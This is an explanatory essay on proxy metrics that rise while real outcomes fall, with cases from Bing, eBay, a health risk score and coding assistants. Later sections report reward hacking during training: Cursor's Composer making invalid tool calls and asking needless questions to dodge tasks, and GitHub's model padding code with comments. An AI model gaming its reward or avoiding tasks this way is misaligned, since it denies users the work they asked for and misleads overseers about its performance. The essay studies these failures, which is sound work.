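Sometimes a measure improves because users are struggling. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. The executives' top long-term goals for Bing included its share of all search queries and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a large improvement on the measures closest to those goals.

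People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, which raised the number of queries. The advertisements had not changed, but they now looked more relevant than the results beside them, so people clicked on them more often.

Kohavi and colleagues show why the query count was a bad guide by splitting it into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

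A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose a search engine has 100 users who each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, or 2,000 queries a month in total. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 raises the total to 2,200, a gain of 10%. If the frustrated users later cut back to 8 sessions a month, the total drops to 1,760, 12% below the original level. The dashboard shows the extra queries the same afternoon, but it can't show the loss until users skip sessions they would otherwise have had.

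An A/B test can't measure changes in the number of users, because its design fixes how many are in each group. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main metric to increase, reasoning that satisfied users return more often. Queries per session are harder to interpret, since they may rise because people need more attempts to finish a task or fall because people have given up. The researchers would reduce this number only if users still complete their tasks, and would try to raise revenue only if doing so doesn't reduce sessions.

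In this case, the team knew about the bug, so it had evidence from outside its metrics. A ranking model rewarded for revenue per user could learn a milder version of the same behaviour, and there would be no bug report. Kohavi and colleagues inferred the long-term loss, without measuring it, by comparison with a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to competitors. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment showed only that two important numbers can rise while the product gets worse.

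There is a little evidence from a change that lasted longer. Commenting on the Bing paper, Linden (2012) recalled that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon because they brought in more revenue in the very short term. They stayed up for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it. This is a former insider's recollection and includes no figures, but it describes an actual fall in the outcome.

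The Bing case is well over a decade old, and experimenters have learned to distrust large gains. In the later book *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, which shares the paper's title, Kohavi describes an automatic alert for experiments that make too much money. The alert usually points to a serious fault, such as a page that shows only advertisements or a system that records each sale twice, but sometimes the gain is real. A new layout for advertisement titles at Bing set off the alert within hours and turned out to have raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Such an alert gives people a reason to investigate, but it would probably miss a system that made the product slightly worse with each of 30 updates and gained 1% in revenue each time.

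### No untreated comparison

A dashboard often counts everything that happens after an action as a result of it. This mistake is easy to make in paid search, where a company pays a search engine each time somebody clicks on its advertisement. The dashboard shows how many of the people who clicked went on to buy, but many of them were looking for the company anyway.

A shop might spend €100 on clicks on its advertisements and earn €10 from each of the 50 people who click and buy something. Its dashboard would show €500 earned for €100 spent. But if 48 of those buyers would otherwise have clicked on the free link just below and bought the same thing, the advertisements caused only two purchases, worth €20, and the shop lost €80.

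Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested this at eBay with a series of large field experiments. A simple statistical comparison of advertising and sales in the company's historical data implied a return on investment of 4,173%. Adjusted for differences between regions and dates, the estimate was still 1,632%, or about $17 of revenue for each dollar spent.

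The researchers then had eBay switch off its advertisements for general product searches in randomly chosen parts of the United States, and compared sales there with sales where the advertisements continued. The estimated return was now −63%, so each dollar spent brought in about 37 cents. The estimate was imprecise, but its entire 95% confidence interval, from −124% to −3%, represents a loss. Advertisements on searches that included eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit.

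Adjusting the historical data had failed because the data didn't record what people intended to buy. Someone who plans to buy a guitar is more likely to buy one, and also more likely to search for guitars and so see the advertisement. The experiments showed that new and infrequent customers responded to the advertisements, but most of the money went on advertising to frequent customers who would have bought anyway.

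The outcome got worse because the advertisements cost more than they brought in, not because they put anyone off buying. A dashboard of attributed sales could not have shown that loss. The experiments measured short-term effects, so they do not rule out a slow benefit from keeping the company's name in view. The difference between the two estimates matters more than either number, and the −63% is not a reliable estimate for a company advertising today because it describes one very well-known brand in an earlier period of search advertising.

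A learned optimiser can make this error larger. If a bidding system is rewarded for purchases that follow a click, it can do well by finding the people most likely to buy anyway, and their purchases will appear on the dashboard as its results. As the system gets better at predicting who will buy, those results can improve even though it may be contributing less. A recommender that shows people films they were about to look up creates the same problem.

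Teams without a comparison group may also overestimate how often their ideas work. Kohavi and colleagues report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. In a growing business, many of the others would have looked successful in a before-and-after comparison. Companies can keep a holdout as the comparison group.

### When the label is itself a proxy

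A label is the value a machine learning model learns to predict. If the label is a proxy, the model can pass every accuracy test and still select the wrong people or products.

Many health systems in the United States use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the score largely determines who gets in. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used score that predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

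The score predicted its label, cost, equally well for Black and White patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes. But among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, and the model accurately reproduced that difference. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with signs of uncontrolled illness within each group. They calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

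More accurate prediction would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose patients in group A receive €1,000 of care for each unit of medical need, while patients in group B receive only €700. A programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least €10,000. Even if the model predicted every patient's cost exactly, patients in group A would qualify with a need of 10, while patients in group B would qualify only with a need of about 14.3.

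Averages can then hide the result. If nine in ten patients at the threshold belong to group A, the average need there is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 14.3, or about 10.4. An analyst who expected 10 would probably be satisfied. The problem becomes obvious only when somebody splits the patients into the right groups and measures need without relying on spending.

Even illness is only a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from such a programme. Lecture slides on the case from MIT OpenCourseWare note the key assumption that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. If some very ill patients gain little from the programme and some moderately ill patients gain a lot, a perfect measure of illness would still select the wrong people. The 46.5% is a calculation about who would be selected under a better score, and the researchers did not observe what happened to patients' health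 under one. The case therefore shows that help went to some people who needed it less than others who missed out, but not that the programme left patients worse off than they would have been without it.

The evidence comes from one score at one academic medical centre, a limitation that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses. However, Obermeyer and colleagues describe the score as typical of the industry, and they later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. Other researchers have developed procedures for checking the choice of proxy. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) asks reviewers whether the predicted value is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The 2025 study tests a tool that compares possible labels, such as total costs, avoidable costs and active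 chronic conditions. It used a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

Routine monitoring has been slower to change. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for regularly checking whether health models already in use produce biased results. A tool that compares labels also works only if somebody has collected alternative labels, so it can't help a company that records only spending.

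### Short windows and other teams' measures

The slowest losses may appear on a dashboard that somebody else watches. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a ranking system that was supposed to show people relevant and useful content and learned from engagement signals such as clicks. People clicked on a growing share of the items they were shown. The model's AUC, which measures how reliably it ranks items that people click on above items that they don't, was stable, and the infrastructure ran normally. Meanwhile, session quality, retention and users' trust gradually declined for several weeks.

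A feedback loop caused this decline. The system showed more of the items that attracted quick clicks, and those clicks trained the next version to show still more of them. The mix shifted towards sensational and repetitive material. The company noticed when retention dipped and internal reviewers raised concerns. It then examined how the content had changed over time and found that the most clicked items were not the ones with high long-term value.

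A team that measures for only a short time could easily miss such a decline. Suppose retention starts at 80%, chance moves the weekly figure by about a point either way, and the ranking system lowers retention by 0.3 points a week. After two weeks retention is down 0.6 points, which looks like chance. The decline is clear after ten weeks, when it reaches 3 points, but by then the team that launched the change has probably moved on to other work, and several later changes could also have caused the drop.

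Dividing the monitoring between teams makes the delay worse. According to Pandey, machine-learning teams watch measures such as AUC, while product teams watch retention and session depth. They use different dashboards, check them at different intervals and may have no agreed way to raise a shared problem. Each team can therefore read its own numbers correctly and still miss the connection. The engineers see a model that predicts clicks well, and the product team sees a small dip that could have many causes.

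The ranking system's failure is one of seven in Pandey's taxonomy. In most of them, one measure continues to look good while something more important gets worse.

| Failure | What still looked healthy | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading error | Each step passed its own checks | An early step chose the wrong client's record, and later steps built on it |
| Hidden tool failure | System logs recorded no failures | Decisions relied on old or missing data |
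| Narrowing output | Click rate and offline accuracy | Users saw highly repetitive content |
| Inconsistent entry points | Each channel performed acceptably alone | The same request got different answers through different channels |
| Wrong explanation | The decisions were correct | The explanation named a feature that hardly mattered |
| Shortcuts under load | Response times and error rates | The system skipped useful information to stay fast |
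| Convergence on a proxy goal | Clicks, AUC and infrastructure | Retention and trust declined |

These are one author's unaudited reports. Pandey names no company and gives no figures from the real systems, so nobody else can check how far retention fell or whether the ranking system caused it. Pandey also doesn't mention a group of users who kept the old ranking, and without one, a competitor's new product could also explain the drop in retention.

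Pandey's experiments do not fill this gap. They use artificial data to test four of the seven failures, but not the ranking failure. The only experimental support for the ranking failure is indirect and comes from a simulation of narrowing output, in which Pandey reduced the number of content categories from 20 to 3 while holding accuracy almost constant. A measure of diversity fell and accuracy did not because Pandey set up the data that way. The account is useful as a description of how a loss can stay hidden between two teams, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

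### What drift alarms compare

Many companies have software meant to warn them when a deployed model goes wrong. Pandey describes the standard products, including Evidently AI, Arize and WhyLabs, as comparing distributions. The software records what a model's inputs and outputs looked like during a reference period, then raises an alarm if recent data look too different. This catches many faults. For example, if a supplier starts reporting weights in grams instead of kilograms, the weights fed into a stock-ordering system will be a thousand times larger and will set off the alarm.

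Whether a proxy still tracks the outcome depends on how the two are related, and that relationship can disappear while the distribution of each stays exactly the same. For example, an invented subscription service has 1,000 users, half of whom click often and half of whom seldom click.

| | Frequent clickers who renew | Occasional clickers who renew | All renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 600 |
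| June | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 600 |

In January, frequent clickers were twice as likely to renew as occasional clickers, so clicks looked like a sensible proxy. By June, clicks no longer predicted renewals. But the numbers of frequent clickers and renewals hadn't changed, so an alarm on either would not have gone off. If a change turned 100 occasional clickers into frequent ones, a team still relying on January's figures would expect 40 extra renewals, though June's figures give no reason to expect any.

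Most drift alarms have even less information, because their data does not include the outcome. Some products also check for concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the value the model predicts. In a ranking system that value is usually a click, so the alarm tests whether the model still predicts clicks, which Pandey's ranking system did throughout. A concept-drift alarm on the health-risk score would likewise have tested whether it still predicted costs.

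A drift alarm might have detected that the ranking system was showing more sensational content, but it could not have shown that this was a loss, since a shift towards better content would also change the distribution. Any successful new system changes what people see, so its engineers will expect an alarm after launch and reset the reference period. Slow changes can also go undetected if the software compares each week only with the one before. If the share of sensational items grows by one percentage point a week, no single week looks unusual, but after 20 weeks the share has grown by 20 points.

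The choice of statistic can also hide the loss. Pandey recommends watching the entropy of a system's output, a measure of how evenly it is spread over categories, as an early warning. In the simulation of narrowing output, the system went from 20 categories in the first week to 8 in the fourth, but entropy rose slightly, from 0.965 to 0.973, because Pandey's version is scaled so that 8 evenly used categories score as high as 20. A simple count of categories showed the change immediately. Neither statistic measures whether 20 categories served users better than 8. For proxy failures like the ranking system's, Pandey also proposes comparing short-term metrics with long-term outcomes, which requires outcome data that drift alarms don't need.

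### Failures nobody noticed, and proxies that held

These five cases are public because somebody noticed a problem and somebody chose to publish it. They don't include failures that nobody noticed or failures that companies discovered and kept to themselves. Proxies that kept tracking the outcome are mostly missing too, because few people would think a metric that still works is worth reporting.

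The published cases therefore can't show how often a healthy dashboard hides a loss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 deployed systems fail in this way. If people notice half of the failures and publish a fifth of those they notice, the public learns of five cases. The public would also learn of five if 500 systems failed but people noticed only 5% of the failures and published a fifth of those.

The delays aren't representative either, because they come only from cases where somebody eventually noticed. OpenAI's users took about two days to notice, Pandey's company several weeks and Amazon some months. A loss that has gone unnoticed for three years isn't in the published cases, so the typical delay is probably longer than they suggest. OpenAI's case is especially unusual because a vast number of people could see the fault for themselves and post it online, whereas the public doesn't see a stock-ordering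 system buy slightly too many garden chairs.

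## What does a coding assistant's acceptance rate measure?

Unlike a year's margin, a coding assistant's acceptance rate is available almost at once. As a programmer types, the assistant displays a possible continuation in grey, and within seconds the programmer either presses Tab to insert it or keeps typing. Companies have used these choices to judge their assistants and to train them.

### GitHub's 2022 study

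Much of the case for the acceptance rate rests on *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study of GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. In early 2022 GitHub emailed a survey to 17,420 users of a free preview version. Respondents said how far they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the answers into a productivity score. They could match 2,047 responses to four weeks of records of what each person had done with Copilot's suggestions.

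The average user saw 1,872 suggestions in that time and accepted 504 of them, or 27%. The researchers also checked the accepted suggestions after ten minutes. For the average user, 46% were unchanged and 76% were mostly unchanged, meaning that edits had affected less than a third of the text. This check is useful because a programmer who accepts a wrong suggestion loses time reading it and then removing it.

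Ziegler and colleagues were surprised to find that the plain acceptance rate correlated best with the productivity score, at 0.24. The share of all shown suggestions that survived ten minutes unchanged had a correlation of 0.17, and the share of accepted suggestions that did so had none. They suggest that a rough draft can help a programmer more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

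The correlation of 0.24 between acceptance rate and reported productivity means that acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% of the variation in productivity scores (0.24² ≈ 0.06). GitHub's *Research*, a blog post about the study, still describes a "strong connection" between usage data and reported productivity. The analysis includes about 12% of the people GitHub emailed. These respondents had all agreed to receive messages from the company, so they may have liked Copilot more than most users did.

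The more important limit is that the study compared acceptance with perceived productivity. Someone who enjoys using Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and also rate it more highly, whether or not they finish their work sooner. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention an earlier experiment in which programmers liked Copilot but did not complete tasks measurably faster.

The correlation was also measured across different users of the same product, so it doesn't show what happens when GitHub changes the product to raise everyone's acceptance rate. Suppose half the users do routine work, where Copilot is often right and saves a lot of time, and the other half do unusual work, where it is rarely right and saves little. Users with higher acceptance rates will then also save more time. If GitHub stopped showing the suggestions that Copilot was least sure of, everyone's acceptance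 rate would rise, but nobody would get additional useful code.

Ziegler and colleagues also describe how to raise the acceptance rate without helping anyone, by cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. If users accept 27 of 100 whole suggestions, they will probably accept both halves of those 27 and reject the first half of the other 73. That makes 54 acceptances out of 127 suggestions, so the rate rises from 27% to 43% for the same code. The researchers still consider the rate useful for comparing small changes to a model, but advise against using it as the only measure of quality.

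### Checking, editing and deleting

In *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), 21 programmers solved short tasks with Copilot, then watched recordings of their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. They spent 22.4% of the average session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, including writing new code. They spent about half of the session on work that existed only because of the assistant, which also included waiting for suggestions, wording prompts and editing Copilot's code. The acceptance rate doesn't count any of this time. The study had no comparison group without Copilot, so it can't show whether the assistant saved more time than it took.

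The recordings also showed that pressing Tab does not always mean approval. Some programmers accepted code before reading it properly, because the editor shows accepted code in colour, which is easier to read than the grey used for suggestions. Others did so because Copilot was offering a function one line at a time, and they could only judge it as a whole. When programmers put off checking, they accepted 98% of suggestions. They later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted unchecked, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the habit inflates acceptance rates, and recommend counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after some period, such as ten minutes.

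A dashboard that tracks acceptance rate would count a suggestion as a success even if the user then deleted most of it. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025), a study of Amazon's coding assistant, one participant accepted the whole of the suggestion "Write a program that prints your favorite color" and then deleted everything after "Write a program tha".

*How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) followed 5,831 suggestions accepted by 1,141 developers. The developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the suggestion. Most suggestions ended up either almost intact or gone. The researchers could include only suggestions they could trace through saved files, so the 31% may not apply to accepted suggestions in general. The abandoned suggestions were not necessarily useless, since a developer can learn something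 from code before deleting it.

The acceptance rate also depends on who is using the assistant. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. They trained a small model to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. The model was right 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Two of its most informative inputs were the editor version and how often the developer had accepted earlier suggestions.

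A company's average acceptance rate can therefore rise because its mix of users has changed. Suppose 100 enthusiasts accept 40% of suggestions and 100 sceptics accept 20%, and each person sees 1,000 suggestions a month. The overall rate is 30%, with 60,000 acceptances. If 50 of the sceptics then switch the assistant off, the rate rises to 33%, although acceptances fall to 50,000.

### Acceptance as a reward

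The code editor Cursor has an assistant called Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025 the company described how it trains Tab on users' responses. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward:

- 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if Tab shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

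0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if *p*, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 0.05, so a system that maximises the reward will show the first and withhold the second. The threshold reflects a judgement about users' time, because three rejections cancel out one acceptance. If Cursor thought interruptions were more disruptive, it could raise the threshold to 50% by using rewards of 0.5 for an acceptance and −0.5 for a rejection.

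During training, the system varies its behaviour, and an algorithm makes the actions that earned high rewards more likely. The algorithm needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one. In 2025 that cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The simplified reward has the same gaps as the acceptance rate. A closing bracket gets the same reward as a complete function, and code that the user deletes a minute later gets the same reward as code that stays for years. It would also encourage cutting suggestions in half. If the user accepts both halves, the total reward is 1.5, but if the user rejects the first half, the penalty is still only 0.25. The expected reward becomes 1.75*p* − 0.25, which is positive whenever *p* is above about 14%, so a system could increase its reward by showing suggestions that the 25% threshold was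 supposed to block. According to Jain, the reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and accounts for a suggestion's size, which may prevent this.

### Fewer suggestions and a higher rate

Jain reports that the new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions hardly moved:

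0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

Suppose the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 25% of them. The new model would show 790, and users would accept 32%.

| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| New model | 790 | 253 | 537 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from the 213 rejected suggestions that users no longer see. (If Jain meant 28 percentage points, the acceptance rate would be 53% and acceptances would have risen by about two-thirds.) Users may well be better off. If reading and dismissing a bad suggestion takes two seconds, they save about seven minutes for every 1,000 suggestions the old model would have shown, and they keep their train of thought.

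But the same figures are possible even if users get less code. The old model's 250 accepted suggestions might have been 200 short ones of 20 characters and 50 long ones of 200, or 14,000 characters in total. If the new model avoids risky long suggestions, its 253 might be 233 short ones and 20 long ones, or 8,660 characters. Users would get 38% less code from the assistant, although the acceptance rate had risen and the number of acceptances had not fallen. Cursor's post gives no figures for the amount of code users accepted or kept.

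JetBrains, another maker of code editors, did publish figures of this kind. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, ran A/B tests of a filter that hides suggestions users seem likely to reject. The filter raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of new code that came from the assistant fell by 10% to 14%. That fall was not statistically significant, as each group had at most about 150 users. A larger test, with about 3,500 users, evaluated a model that decides whether to request a suggestion at all. Acceptance rose by 2.7% and the assistant's share of code fell by 2.4%, and both changes were significant.

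This is direct evidence that the acceptance rate can rise while the assistant contributes less. It doesn't show that the programmers did worse, because the assistant's share of code is also a proxy, and the missing suggestions might not have been worth the interruption. De Moor and colleagues say that their current metrics mainly improve perceived productivity. They also say that effects need to be tracked over longer periods, but don't specify how long.

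### From accepted code to retained code

GitHub reached a similar conclusion about Copilot. *The road to better completions* says that GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for "accepted-and-retained characters", the amount of suggested text that stays in the code, among other measures. GitHub reports that a new model increased this amount by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The new model also responded 35% faster, which may explain part of both gains, because a suggestion is useless once the programmer has typed past it.

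GitHub trained the new model with reinforcement learning, using a reward meant to favour correct, relevant and helpful code. Early versions of the reward pushed the model too far towards long suggestions, which it padded with comments (notes for human readers that don't affect what a program does). GitHub calls this reward hacking, and added penalties for unnecessary comments.

Counting retained characters would not necessarily have exposed the problem. A programmer may delete a wrong line because the program fails, but a needless comment never causes a failure. If the assistant adds 60 characters of comments to 120 characters of code and the programmer keeps everything, the retained text grows by 50% and the program does exactly what it did before. Besides A/B tests, GitHub evaluates new models by running their code against tests, having another language model score the code, and asking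 its own developers to try the models. Reading the code is more likely to reveal needless comments than counting characters is.

Cursor measures retention for its agent, which carries out whole tasks and can edit many files. The measure, which Heule and Katz call the Keep Rate in *Continually improving our agent harness*, is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction. The company treats a user moving on to the next feature as strong evidence that the agent succeeded, and assumes the agent failed if the user pastes in an error message.

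Retention is harder to inflate than acceptance, because a suggestion no longer counts as a success if the user accepts it just to see the code in colour and then deletes it. But it is hard to choose when to measure retention. After thirty seconds it is little different from acceptance, and after three months many deletions will have nothing to do with the quality of the original suggestion. In GitHub's 2022 data, moreover, users who kept more of what they accepted did not report being more productive.

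Code can also stay in a project because nobody has looked at it. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, from Cursor's usage data, that the share of developers using Cursor who let agents commit code (record it in the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10% to about 40% within a month in 2026. These developers may be right to trust newer models, and may rely on automated tests. But their moving on to the next feature is much weaker evidence that the code is good than it would be if they had read it.

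### Training on live use

In March 2026 Cursor announced that it was also training Composer, the model behind its agent, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for serious regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

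This process produced two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the commands with which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls from the training data. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward. If a success earned 1 and a failure earned −1, a real attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

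Tab's simplified reward also gives zero for doing nothing. Cursor intended this, because it is often best to show no suggestion while someone is typing. But a user who has asked an agent to fix a bug is waiting for a result, so a reward that gives the agent an easy way to avoid the task has a serious fault.

The second hack was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave it no incentive to stop asking, and the share of interactions in which it edited code dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward until the editing rate stabilised.

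A retention rate could have made this failure look like progress. Suppose users make 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones, and keep 90% of the edits for easy requests and 50% for hard ones. If Composer attempts every request, users keep 54 + 20 = 74 of 100 edits. If it asks questions instead of attempting the hard requests, they keep 54 of 60. Retention rises from 74% to 90%, but 20 fewer requests end in a useful edit. The edit count reveals the change because it drops when Composer doesn't make an edit. Cursor could spot the problem this way because it was already counting edits. The count would not have changed if the model had made the same number of edits but written worse code.

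Cursor also reports an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5. Edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor is reporting on its own product and gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the user responses used to calculate the reward, so the test may share some of the reward's errors, as OpenAI's test of its flattering ChatGPT update did.

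### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit mistakes, because every step between the user's action and the reward can contain one. But they argue that hacks are harder to sustain than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, while real users want to get something done and will object if the model doesn't do it. If the reward "truly captures what users want", they write, raising it leads by definition to a better model, and each attempted hack serves as a bug report.

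The conclusion follows if the condition holds, but whether it holds is in doubt. Both of Cursor's hacks happened because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users who received a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but this had no effect on training because Cursor was discarding those examples. Engineers had to find the fault and correct the reward, because training would not otherwise have discouraged the behaviour.

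Live use can reveal faults that a fixed set of tests misses, because users do things that no test designer thought of and complain about problems that nobody was looking for. This helps most with failures that users notice and dislike immediately. Users may not notice a security hole or a duplicated function for months, if ever, and they may reward a fault such as flattery. Users who give up on the product stop supplying data.

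Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so training can account only for problems that appear within that hour. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be less frequent, but each response would cover a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That would bring the reward closer to the outcome, although a user who approves a new feature on the day it arrives still doesn't know how much work it will take to maintain.

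## Do early efficiency gains last and reach the final outcome?

Users can't judge on the first day how much maintenance the code will need. Researchers can find out by returning to a project months later, or by following code from the first line to the finished product. Most studies of this kind find that early gains shrink before they reach the outcome. There is less evidence that the outcome gets worse, and that evidence is weaker.

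### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects on GitHub that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the first Cursor configuration file in the project's public history. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but used the same main programming language and had been similarly active.

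A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the change in the comparison projects from the change in the adopting projects over the same months. The result is the effect of adoption, provided that both groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

The researchers measured speed by commits (recorded changes) and lines of code added. They measured quality with SonarQube, which scans code without running it, counts warnings about possible faults, and scores complexity, meaning how hard the code is for a person to follow.

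| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
| Warnings | +30.3% |
| Complexity | +41.6% |
| Duplicated code | +7.0%, indistinguishable from zero |

The average gains in speed reflect a short burst of activity. Commits rose by 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and after that neither measure of speed showed a significant gain. Lines added rose by 281.3%, to almost four times the expected level, in one of those two months. (The paper's results section gives this figure for the second month, but its introduction describes a three- to fivefold rise in the first.) Warnings and complexity were still higher six months after adoption.

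A company that judged Cursor after four weeks would have seen commits rise by more than half, but by the third month it would have been working at roughly its old speed, on code that was harder to follow.

The burst of speed is better established than the damage to the code. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, and all three methods showed a rise in lines added. But one of them estimated that warnings fell by 10.5% and complexity by 3.8%, with neither change distinguishable from zero. They think this method may have missed a real effect because it analyses each month's adopters separately, and many of those groups contain fewer than 100 projects. They still advise caution about the quality results.

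A warning also does not always indicate a bug. In a partial sample, new warnings about naming conventions rose from about 12 to 33 per project per month, while those about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 and those about security from 1.8 to 3.8. The sample has no comparison group, and a project that produces more code will get more warnings of most kinds.

### Why did the burst of speed fade?

One possible reason is that complicated code slows later work. He et al. tested this with a second model, which relates the lines a project adds in one month to the state of its code the month before. More complexity and more warnings both predicted less new code.

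The paper overstates the size of this effect. It gives a 64.5% fall in lines added when complexity doubles, but the model's coefficient is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by

2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61

That is a fall of 39%. For a doubling of warnings, the same correction turns the paper's 50.3% into about 33%.

The measured rise in complexity was 41.6%, which by the same formula would reduce new code by about 22%. That reduction is too small to cancel the burst. In the model, complexity would have to reach more than four times its original level to do so, which He and colleagues consider unlikely.

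The study also suggests that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. It counts a project as an adopter from its first configuration file onwards, whether or not anyone still uses the tool. Projects still produced more code in months when developers edited their Cursor settings. This fits the explanation, although developers may also be more likely to adjust their settings in busy months.

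Companies may see a different pattern because employees may have to keep using an annoying tool that volunteers could drop, and companies that require code review may catch more of the faults. The study covers versions of Cursor in use up to August 2025, and it doesn't measure whether the software became more or less useful.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the production process. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub who had adopted one of three generations of tools:

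- autocomplete, represented by GitHub Copilot in 2022
- interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches, such as Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025
- autonomous agents, which take a task and return finished changes, such as OpenAI's Codex in 2025

They compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been unreliable because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table shows average increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

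| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Reports of this study quote two sets of figures that seem to conflict because only one set is cumulative. The increases of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases add up the effects of all the generations (for commits, 36 + 109 + 34 = 179, or about 180%). The increases of 741% in lines and 20% in releases are for interactive agents alone.

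In these percentages, "lines" means lines added plus lines deleted, so replacing one line counts as two. "Releases" means the number of projects that published at least one release in a given week, among those the developer had worked on in the previous 12 weeks. Five releases of one project in a week therefore count once, and a colleague's release counts too.

The study also averages each developer's percentage change. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. A company whose developers all work full time should therefore not expect the average increase of 109%.

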